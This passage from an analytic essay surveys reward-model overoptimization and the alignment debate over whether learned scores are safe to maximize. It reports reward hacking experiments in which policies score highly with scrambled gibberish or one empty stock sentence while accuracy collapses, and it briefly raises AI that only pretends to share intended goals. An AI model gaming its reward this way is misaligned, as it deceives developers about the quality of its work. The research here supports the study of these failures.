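Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ when the starting model writes the responses. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Now take a policy that makes them occur 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average reward rises by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence is only

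$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.15$$

A policy can achieve a similar gain at a lower divergence if its errors are rarer and larger. If it produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it also gains at least 10 points, at a divergence of 0.0003. With even rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Its true reward hardly changes, because almost all its responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

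The trick does not work when errors are normally distributed. An error of 1,000 standard deviations has a probability of about $e^{-500{,}000}$, so producing such an error 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

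To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. For random strings of tokens, the result for one of the reward models was less clear. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of 13.35. Picking the best ordinary responses would gain far more at the same divergence.

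This is reassuring about heavy tails, but it is hard to reconcile with the falling gold rewards that Gao and colleagues observed. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality. If errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre responses, hard selection on the proxy ends with mediocre responses, even though no tail is heavy. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a stronger search might find such errors in open reward models.

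An exhaustive search is feasible only for very short responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. This finds each model's highest-scoring one-token answer, but longer answers could score higher.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The closest counterpart to a fooling image in text comes from Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using only the scores of a frozen reward model. The policy wrote ordinary sentences, but a fixed scrambling step replaced the tokens with others, so the reward model scored nonsense. In one version, they used the reward model's vocabulary to decode token numbers from a different vocabulary. In the other, they swapped the tokens using a fixed random shuffle.

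The main target, built on a Llama model, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. A second target used a Qwen model. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts and, in brackets, the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
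| Trained policy, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Trained policy, shuffled tokens | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model scored GPT-5's story at +30.63 and a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages at +43.75.

The mathematics of preference training doesn't determine whether strange text gets a high or low score by default, but these two reward models gave random tokens low scores. A search can still find strange text that scores high. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and training raised that average by more than 60 points. Search also made the difference for the dotted canvases that fooled image encoders.

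It is less clear what raises the reward model's score. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the mismatched vocabularies at different points, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about +7 on average. The complete responses, up to 256 tokens longer, scored above +30. The score should have risen steadily with length if many fragments each added a little, so it must depend on how the parts combine or on how the response ends.

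The experiment shows that a leading reward model scores some gibberish higher than good answers, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can find this gibberish from scores alone. It does not show that a policy in normal training would find it. The scrambling turned every fluent sentence into nonsense before the reward model scored it, so the policy had almost no way to produce a good answer and could only move from lower-scoring gibberish to higher-scoring gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the KL penalty.

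A rough calculation suggests how much that penalty matters. If a starting model gives each of the 2,048 tokens in a piece of gibberish a probability of 1 in 20,000, the whole response has a probability of about $e^{-20{,}000}$. The best gibberish scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so a penalty of $\beta = 0.0013$ or more would cancel its advantage. The necessary penalty would be larger in practice, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models assign higher probabilities to text that repeats itself. Xue's overoptimized runs used 0.0005, though on a reward model with a different scale. A typical penalty may therefore be enough to cancel the gibberish's advantage. With a very weak penalty, the gibberish may still score higher than fluent answers but be hard to find, because a policy that starts from fluent text would almost never sample it.

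### Fluent mathematics with wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) let a policy write, without any scrambling, to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the answer as a whole. True quality is easy to measure in mathematics because the final answer is either right or wrong. Two of the three models they tested, both from Skywork, estimate the chance of success, so a solution gets the score given after its last step. The third, from Qwen, looks for errors, so a solution gets the score of its worst step.

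Tiwari and colleagues first made small edits to existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in most cases, as it should. Some serious faults also had little effect. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 on the Qwen model but by only 0.15 on the larger Skywork model. Removing the question altogether lowered it by 0.07 on Qwen and 0.20 on Skywork, so the solutions kept most of their score.

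They next used the reward models' gradients to find strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search used eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers then tested the strings on eight solutions to problems from 2025. These are the results for strings of 100 tokens:

| Reward model | 2024 problems, before | 2024 problems, after | 2025 problems, before | 2025 problems, after |
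|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion weights | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The string fooled the smallest model badly and worked almost as well on new problems. It consisted largely of connecting words such as "therefore" and formatting marks. The larger Skywork model's scores rose only slightly, and the Qwen model's did not rise at all. Tiwari and colleagues think the Qwen model's scoring rule protects it, since only the worst step counts and a string that improves one step may spoil another. But the search against the Qwen model ended below its starting score, which shows that the search failed to find a maximum, not that no such string exists. AlexNet also seemed to resist static until someone ran the search for longer.

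In the last test, a policy with 1.5 billion weights trained on the 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed considerably. With the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

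That sentence contains no mistake, so a check for mistakes gives no basis for lowering the score. The gradient search had failed to fool the same Qwen model with optimized tokens, but it had to keep the flawed steps in the solution. The policy could leave them out, and it succeeded with fluent text. Resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by having the trained policy's solutions to 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 points gained, or 43%, which they attribute to style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems barely moved and rephrasing may leave some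 features of style intact, such as a solution's length or its division into steps.

The experiment has no comparison run in which correct answers earn the reward. These problems are very hard for such a small policy, so accuracy might have stayed low anyway. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a policy that was learning to edit code and earned a reward only if the result passed a check, which it almost never did. Within half an hour its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Nearly every response in a batch had the same reward of zero, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. An empty response can therefore come from a task that is too hard as well as from a reward model that is easy to fool. The Qwen run differs because its process reward model gave a perfect score, whereas the check on the code still recorded failure.

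### Where learned reward models are still in use

Developers in 2026 can avoid learned reward models on tasks that a program can check by rule, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running tests on code. Zhang and colleagues explain that the reinforcement learning method they used came out of work on mathematics with rule-based checks, but that open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no such rule, so they rely on a learned reward model for the training signal. Both models they targeted were fixed and published, so others can download them and train against them.

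Developers also still use learned scores for mathematics. According to Tiwari and colleagues, they use process reward models to train reasoning models and to choose between partial solutions while a model is working on an answer. Choosing between partial solutions doesn't change the policy's weights, but it still selects for a high score from a frozen network, as best-of-$n$ does. Neither paper shows how much of a leading company's training depends on a frozen reward model rather than on rule-based checks or a reward model that developers keep updating.

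A rule is frozen too, and it can be incomplete. For example, a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. But comparing a number with the correct one is just as reliable when the surrounding text is strange, and it gives developers a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on the reward model. In the mathematics experiments, anyone who looked at the accuracy could see that the rewards were meaningless. Tasks such as writing a story or giving advice still need a learned reward model because they have no answer key, which also makes the model's errors hardest to detect there.

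## What happens when the target is retrained

In nearly all the experiments so far, the scoring network stayed fixed while the optimizer found its mistakes. The obvious remedy is to label those mistakes and retrain the network on them. If networks are easy to exploit because they are frozen, this should help. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers since 2014 and on reward models since 2017, with mixed results.

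### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against a classifier, put them in a new class, and trained another network on the enlarged dataset. They then ran the same search against the new network. The extra class lets softmax assign probability to "none of these". The earlier cat picture had logits of 0 for cat and −6 for each of the two other classes, which gave 99.5% confidence in cat. If the new class gets a logit of 5, that confidence drops to 0.7%. But if a search raises the cat logit to 10 while the new class stays at 5, confidence returns to 99.3%. The new class therefore protects the network only if its logit is also high for the images the new search finds.

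On MNIST, networks retrained on fooling images could still be fooled. The researchers trained a sequence of fifteen networks, adding 6,000 fooling images to the training set for the second and 1,000 more for each later one. Fooling images made up 19,000 of the last network's 79,000 training images. The median confidence of newly evolved images was 99.99% on the first network and 99.15% on the fifteenth. It fell to 72.5% on the fourth and 76.1% on the seventh, but was above 97% again on the next network each time. The error rate on real digits stayed at about 1% throughout.

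On ImageNet, a single round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs remained 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling unless the new class was much larger than an ordinary one (9,000 images compared with about 1,300).

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the retrained network had learned, they gave it 70 images from Picbreeder, which uses the same encoding. Although the network had never trained on images like these, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had evidently learned to spot CPPN images in general, which explains why it was so hard to fool in the next search. However, people can recognize what the Picbreeder images show, so the network was rejecting images for their style, whether or not they showed anything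 recognizable.

### Retraining against three kinds of search

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with three classifiers and three search methods. They added 10,000 fooling images to the training data as a 1,001st class, then retrained only the final layer of each classifier. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining. The one-pixel search, SPOOF, had 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 after it, because the classifiers' confidence in its images was still rising at 50,000.

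| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 90.8% → 84.0% | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 75.4% |
| Direct, extended budget | 99.9% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 99.5% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.9% → 97.2% | 98.0% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining worked in one case out of nine. ResNet-50 became very resistant to evolved static, but with the larger budget SPOOF still found images that it classified with near certainty. ViT-B/16 became almost no more resistant to any of the searches.

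AlexNet's result for CPPN images is hard to reconcile with the fall to 11.7% in 2014, since the two experiments used similar numbers of fooling images. The most likely reason for the difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained all the layers, which took about ten days, while Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last. Their retrained classifier could therefore only draw new boundaries among features that the old one already computed. If those features are nearly the same for a fooling image and a real starfish, no final layer can separate them. Retraining all of ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 might have worked better.

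Each search apparently faced a classifier retrained on images from that same search. This makes the failures more significant, because SPOOF still found new fooling images after the classifier had trained on thousands of dotted canvases. It also means nobody has shown that resistance to one search carries over to another, so it is safest to assume that any protection is specific to the search that supplied the retraining images.

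### Labels gathered during training

In these experiments, the researchers froze each retrained classifier before running the next search. The alternative is to keep training the scorer while the optimizer works, as a generative adversarial network does with its discriminator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this with a reward model for policies that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Throughout training, people, or a program with access to the true score, compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds.

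Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected all the labels at the beginning, to test whether their timing mattered. Both versions used 700 labels for each robot task and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for each Atari game. This is a cleaner test of freezing than the image experiments, where retraining also added data. The reward model trained only on early labels did poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, producing extremely long, repetitive rallies. The researchers explain that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

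*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points out that a fixed set of comparisons leaves a similar gap for text. The gap was probably wider in the games, because those policies started out acting at random and the early clips contained no competent play, whereas a language model already writes fluently when its training against a reward model begins.

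Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of expert play. On their fullest schedule, the reward model for each of nine games learned from 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more during training. They saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Even with fresh labels, though, policies trained on comparisons in the game Private Eye did much worse than policies that only imitated the expert, unless the researchers also used the recordings as examples of preferred play.

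### Four rounds with a language model

Developers of language models more often retrain in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, freeze it, and optimize the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), studied four such rounds with a policy of 410 million weights. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion weights picked the better response in each pair. They trained a proxy reward model with 70 million weights on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

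In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, but that proxy had 4,000 comparisons by the last round, and more data reduces overoptimization anyway. A more informative version used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so its last proxy had no more data than its first, yet it also prevented the collapse. The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number, since 1,000 comparisons of an optimized policy's responses protected against further optimization better than 1,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses.

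The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide large errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Each new proxy was accurate for responses close to those it was trained on but became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less similar to them, so the original problem recurred in every round, though less severely.

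A better reward model also did not repair a policy that had already overoptimized an earlier one. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety over long training. If a policy no longer produces good answers, there are none for the new reward model to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer weights worked better on average, but it did not recover the most severely overoptimized runs.

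Would more rounds eventually settle the matter? Wolf and colleagues describe the end point as a reward model that retraining would leave unchanged:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)} \, \ell(x, y; \phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses that results from optimizing a policy against $\phi^*$, and $\ell$ is the reward model's loss. Such a reward model is as accurate as it can be on the responses it leads the policy to produce. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to this point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly.

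Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition. Suppose response A scores 0.01 points more than response B, and the starting model finds them equally likely. With the penalty that Wolf and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.0001$, the optimal policy makes A $e^{100}$ times as likely as B. If retraining lowers A's score by 0.02, the optimal policy makes B more likely by the same factor. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows how a small correction can shift the policy towards kinds of responses that are absent from the new reward model's training data. The MNIST results suggest something similar for classifiers, with jumps from 72.5% to 97.6% and from 76.1% to 99.96% between successive networks.

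### Looking for the errors first

A developer can also search for a reward model's mistakes before using it as a target. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy specifically to find responses that one reward model, $R_1$, overrates. They used a second reward model, $R_2$, to indicate which high scores were undeserved. Their method, Adv-RM, gives this policy the reward

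$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, and $C$ is a constant that keeps the reward in the second case below that in the first. The policy's response therefore has to score well enough under $R_1$ before a low score under $R_2$ can increase its reward. Since $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, the largest rewards go to responses with very low $R_2$ scores.

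The approach assumes that a response is bad if the two models disagree strongly on it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy. Disagreement is thus a useful warning when extreme, but penalizing all of it during normal training would mostly add noise.

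The researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary response and recorded the ordinary one as preferred, so they needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. They then froze the resulting reward model and trained normal policies against it. These policies kept improving on their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

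This shows that a frozen target can be made considerably harder to exploit before optimization against it begins. The benefit was mainly stability, since the best score in a test with a gold reward model was only slightly higher than before. Standard tests would hardly have revealed the improvement. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

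Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly. Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this shows resistance only to this particular search, and the same limit applies to retrained classifiers. The adversarial policy generates ordinary language, so it may never produce the token sequences that Zhang and colleagues found by scrambling a policy's output. They leave retraining on such gibberish to future work.

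### Updating the reward model without new judgments

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, a 2026 method that updates the reward model after every step of policy training, again with no new labels. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations as well as the text of each response. At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and trains the reward model on that pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second term in the loss widens the differences between the scores. Training changes only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the activations, so the updates add little computation.

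The table shows results for one training algorithm. The first two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with reference answers and corrects the result for length. The last column gives win rates for a different policy's summaries of Reddit posts.

| Reward model during policy training | Llama 3, dialogue | Qwen 2.5, dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
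| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary, scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M, frozen | 24.4% | 15.8% | 50.6% |
| R2M, updated | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on all three tasks. But updating an ordinary reward model's scoring layer during training made the summaries worse than leaving it frozen, so updating the target is not enough by itself to improve results. The labels for these updates came from the reward model's own scores, so if it gives the highest score to a bad response, the update treats that response as preferred and may raise its score further.

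R2M's updates have the same weakness, but the policy's activations seem to supply the missing information, which would explain R2M's advantage. When the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, Llama 3's win rate dropped from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the result with an ordinary frozen reward model. Updating the reward models also raised their accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% in the Qwen experiment and to 78.6% in the Llama experiment.

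It is less clear that R2M prevents overoptimization. Encouragingly, policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting models than those trained with a frozen reward model and still got better win rates. But the runs had a set length, and a reward model that is more accurate on ordinary responses could also produce higher win rates by the end of them. A stronger test would continue training until the true reward peaked under each reward model, then compare the two peaks.

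### The cost and quality of new labels

New human judgments were cheap in the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in a run. A typical comparison took three to five seconds because the clips were short. Comparing two long answers to a technical question takes far longer and may require an expert. Adv-RM avoids the expense of human comparisons but uses three times as much computing as ordinary training, 672 hours on Nvidia A100 processors compared with 224.

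Retraining also depends on judges correctly assessing responses they have not seen before. The studies that measure its benefits mostly assume that they do. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward model both supplies the labels and measures the result, so the experiment cannot detect that model's errors. The timing experiment with robots and Atari games used labels computed from the true score, so they were always correct.

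Human labels worked somewhat less well than computed ones. In the robot tasks, they were between half as useful and equally useful, except in one task where they worked better. In the game Q*bert, policies trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. Longer clips might have solved that problem, but some faults in a written answer are hard to see even if the labeller reads all of it.

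Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, and their results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Each attack produced a response that the reward model scored above an ordinary one. The table gives the share of these pairs in which a judge preferred the ordinary response.

| Reward model attacked | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 99% | 99% |
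| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion weights | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion weights | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks on Skywork's model could just repeat the prompt, and none of the three judges was fooled. Those on Llama-Nemotron could hide gibberish in the middle of a long text. Llama 405B preferred the ordinary response in only about a quarter of these pairs, while people did so in more than four-fifths. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a pair counted only if the AI judge preferred the same response in both orders of presentation. Even so, a developer who used Llama 405B to label new comparisons would have left most of these errors uncorrected.

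Adv-RM automatically labels the attack as the worse response in every pair, but for two of the three reward models, people did not prefer the ordinary response in about a fifth of the pairs they judged. If the retraining pairs are similar, about a fifth of the new labels may teach the reward model a preference that people do not have.

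## The dispute over what the analogy shows

Years before the first fooling images, people were arguing about whether a machine could safely maximize a learned score. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed training simple machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result, in effect a frozen reward model, as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a superintelligent machine built to maximize smiles would fill space with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that by the time anyone could build such a machine, its recognizer would be more accurate than people and wouldn't classify a microscopic pattern as a happy person.

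This reply depends on accuracy on ordinary cases carrying over to whatever a maximizer finds, and the fooling experiments are evidence against that. The network that learned to pick out self-copying programs was almost perfect on its test set, yet the hill climbs against it never found a self-copying program. Yudkowsky's smiley-face outcome doesn't follow either, because the highest-scoring input might not look like anything recognizable, and a machine might not maximize its recognizer's score at all.

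### Learned faces and learned values

Deep learning gave the optimists a better example. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous for humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine with nearly all human values, but no sense of boredom, might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever.

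Grace answers that this only shows what happens when someone removes a whole component. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, but networks that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She points to a website of computer-generated faces, almost all of which look normal, though she once saw one made of green goo. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory may forget boredom, but a network trained on many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind.

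Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human values $d$. People's values also differ from one another, so the outcome can be acceptable even if $d$ is not zero, and more training data should reduce $d$. She acknowledges that training could accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case $d$ could be any size. Otherwise, she thinks $d$ may be very small.

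Whether a small $d$ is enough depends on how one measures it. Let $r(x)$ be the true value of an outcome and $\hat r(x)$ the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If $x^*$ is the best outcome and $\hat x$ is the one with the highest learned score, then

$$r(\hat x) \ge \hat r(\hat x) - \delta \ge \hat r(x^*) - \delta \ge r(x^*) - 2\delta$$

If the score is never off by more than $\delta$, a maximizer loses at most $2\delta$, and Grace's conclusion holds. But suppose the score is exact except on one outcome in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. The average error is then 0.0001, but a maximizer may still choose that outcome. The guarantee requires a limit on the largest error, and training and testing on examples measure something closer to the average.

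### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied to Grace by asking what the maximally face-like image looks like. Experiments on classes other than faces suggest that the answer depends on the network and the search method. Maximizing an ordinary classifier's confidence can produce images that look like static or scattered dots, while gradient ascent on an adversarially trained classifier can produce recognizable objects.

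Grace's defenders object that face generators don't perform the operation Soares is asking about. A generator turns random numbers into a picture resembling its training data, without searching for the picture that scores highest on any face detector. The random numbers usually come from a bell curve centred on zero, and setting them all to zero, their most probable value, also gives an ordinary face. No one knows which picture would most excite the face-detecting cells in a human brain, but even if it were very strange, people would still know what faces look like.

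The rejoinder is that an optimizer needs a way to judge quality. Someone who wants an outstanding essay gains little from a supply of typical ones and has to be able to tell which essays are good. If a machine searches for better essays than people write, its measure of quality has to stay accurate on the essays it finds. Modelling ordinary essays is easier, and success at it doesn't show that the measure would be accurate on the essays found by the search.

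These two operations are the ends of a continuous range. Some image generators use a classifier to steer their samples towards a class $y$. Ideally, a steered generator produces image $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^s$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the unsteered generator would produce the image and $s$ is the strength of the steering. At $s = 1$, Bayes' rule makes this the distribution of typical members of the class. As $s$ grows, the classifier's confidence increasingly decides the outcome. The formula is also the solution to the KL-penalized training problem, with $p(x)$ as the starting model, $\log p(y \mid x)$ as the reward and $s = 1/\beta$.

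Suppose the classifier is 50% confident in an ordinary picture and 99.99% confident in an unrecognizable one that the generator makes $10^{20}$ times less often. At $s = 1$, the unrecognizable picture's probability relative to the ordinary one about doubles but remains negligible. At $s = 100$, it grows by a factor of about $10^{30}$, making the unrecognizable picture about ten billion times as likely as the ordinary one. Face generators work well because their users keep $s$ near the low end of this range.

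Keeping a model's outputs typical is a drawback if the goal is to do something new. In the GARDO experiments, a strong KL penalty made an image generator worse at drawing larger numbers of objects than its training prompts had asked for. People who want AI to find unusual solutions will therefore have reason to loosen such constraints.

The faces on Grace's website also came from a generative adversarial network, so the discriminator that scored them was not frozen during training. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator could collapse onto the single picture that scores highest. A discriminator that keeps learning can prevent this, because it learns to classify as fake any picture the generator makes too often. The website is therefore better evidence of what a generator can learn from a scorer that keeps updating than of the safety of a fixed one.

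Diffusion models can also generate good faces without any discriminator. This supports Grace's narrower claim that learning from data can capture a complicated concept without leaving out an obvious part of it. Some of her critics accept this and say the difficulty was always to make an AI care about human values, since a capable one would understand them anyway. Yudkowsky's 2008 account was less clear-cut, because he described the problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no set of training examples fully marks out.

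A language model that can describe a good summary may still learn to write bad ones if the reward model scores them higher, because training adjusts the policy to raise its score. Better understanding helps only if developers find a way to build it into the score, or into whatever else determines the policy's behaviour.

### Whether a scorer can be made robust

A learned score would be safe to maximize if its errors were small everywhere the optimizer could reach. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether machine learning could achieve this kind of robustness, with Christiano more hopeful. Research on adversarial examples has since provided some support for both views.

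Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are "features" and not "bugs". They made invisible changes to images until a network assigned them to the wrong class, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network still classified many ordinary images correctly, so the changes must have contained patterns that really do predict the class. On this account, the first network had learned something true about the data that people don't use, and adversarial training can discourage a network from relying on such patterns.

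Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from aberrations in the classifier and not from the data distribution, so predictive patterns in the data don't explain all adversarial examples. The two kinds need different remedies. Giving up a predictive pattern can reduce accuracy, which may be part of why the robust classifier that generated recognizable objects did so poorly on ordinary photographs. Correcting an aberration need not reduce accuracy, but someone has to find it or change the training so that it doesn't arise.

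Reward models probably have errors of both kinds. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, length predicts their choices, and a model that rewards it has learned a real pattern in the data. More comparisons from the same annotators would only confirm that pattern. The high scores for scrambled tokens look more like an aberration, since annotators are unlikely to have preferred such text. Training the reward model on examples labelled as bad might remove that error, though searches often still found fooling images after image classifiers were retrained on earlier ones.

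Both results concern small changes to real images, so neither establishes how a network will respond to images of static. The relevant set for a policy is the responses it can reach, which may be much smaller than the set of all responses but much larger than the set of responses close to the training data.

### Wanting a high grade

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner shifted the focus from the scorer to the agent. He compared a child whose mother has raised him to care about working hard with a child who cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans. The second child has a reason to look for plans that fool his mother. The first does not, even if his mother's approval helped form his values, and he has a reason to avoid any plan he suspects only seems good.

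Turner calls an agent of the second kind a grader-optimizer, because the grade is the main or only thing it pursues. An agent can use an evaluation to choose without being a grader-optimizer. For example, a man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. He would become one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. His search would then cover an enormous number of plans, including any that would trick his own judgment.

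A search for fooling images is pure grader-optimization, since the program does nothing except raise the classifier's score. A trained policy may be different, because it can answer without using the reward model once training ends. The classifier experiments can't show whether the policy has learned to seek high scores or to write helpful answers.

Turner's distinction is less reassuring about training itself, and he did not claim that it settled what goes wrong there. Training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the policy represents the score as a goal. The optimizer adjusted the weights until the policy summarized Reddit posts in long runs of misspelled phrases, and this did not require the policy to aim for a high score.

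Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an agent with its own values can be just as dangerous if those values are slightly wrong. Suppose developers want an agent that makes diamonds, but mistakenly reward it for a plan that only produces pictures of diamonds. The agent may come to value the pictures. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and so make diamonds in training but vast amounts of quartz later. In both cases, the agent uses all its abilities to pursue the wrong thing, without having to deceive a grader.

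Even an agent that does value diamonds could end up testing the limits of the concept. It might find a more efficient process that leaves a few impurities, then have to decide whether the product is still a diamond. Its search for efficiency would keep producing borderline cases like this. Comparing only two or three plans at a time doesn't remove the problem, because a powerful plan generator may already have done most of the selecting.

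Turner answers that values need not be perfect. He thinks of them as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, so losing or distorting one may change little. An odd influence that took over only when the agent saw a particular QR code would probably leave most of its life unchanged. Shah agrees that values can be imperfect but says graders can be too, as long as the agent can't exploit their remaining errors.

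The remaining disagreement is about how large the errors are and how hard anything searches for them. Turner is right that an agent trying to avoid errors in its judgment should run into fewer of them than one trying to find them. But the wish to avoid errors also comes from training, and it may not be enough. People talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies while sincerely trying to work out what is good.

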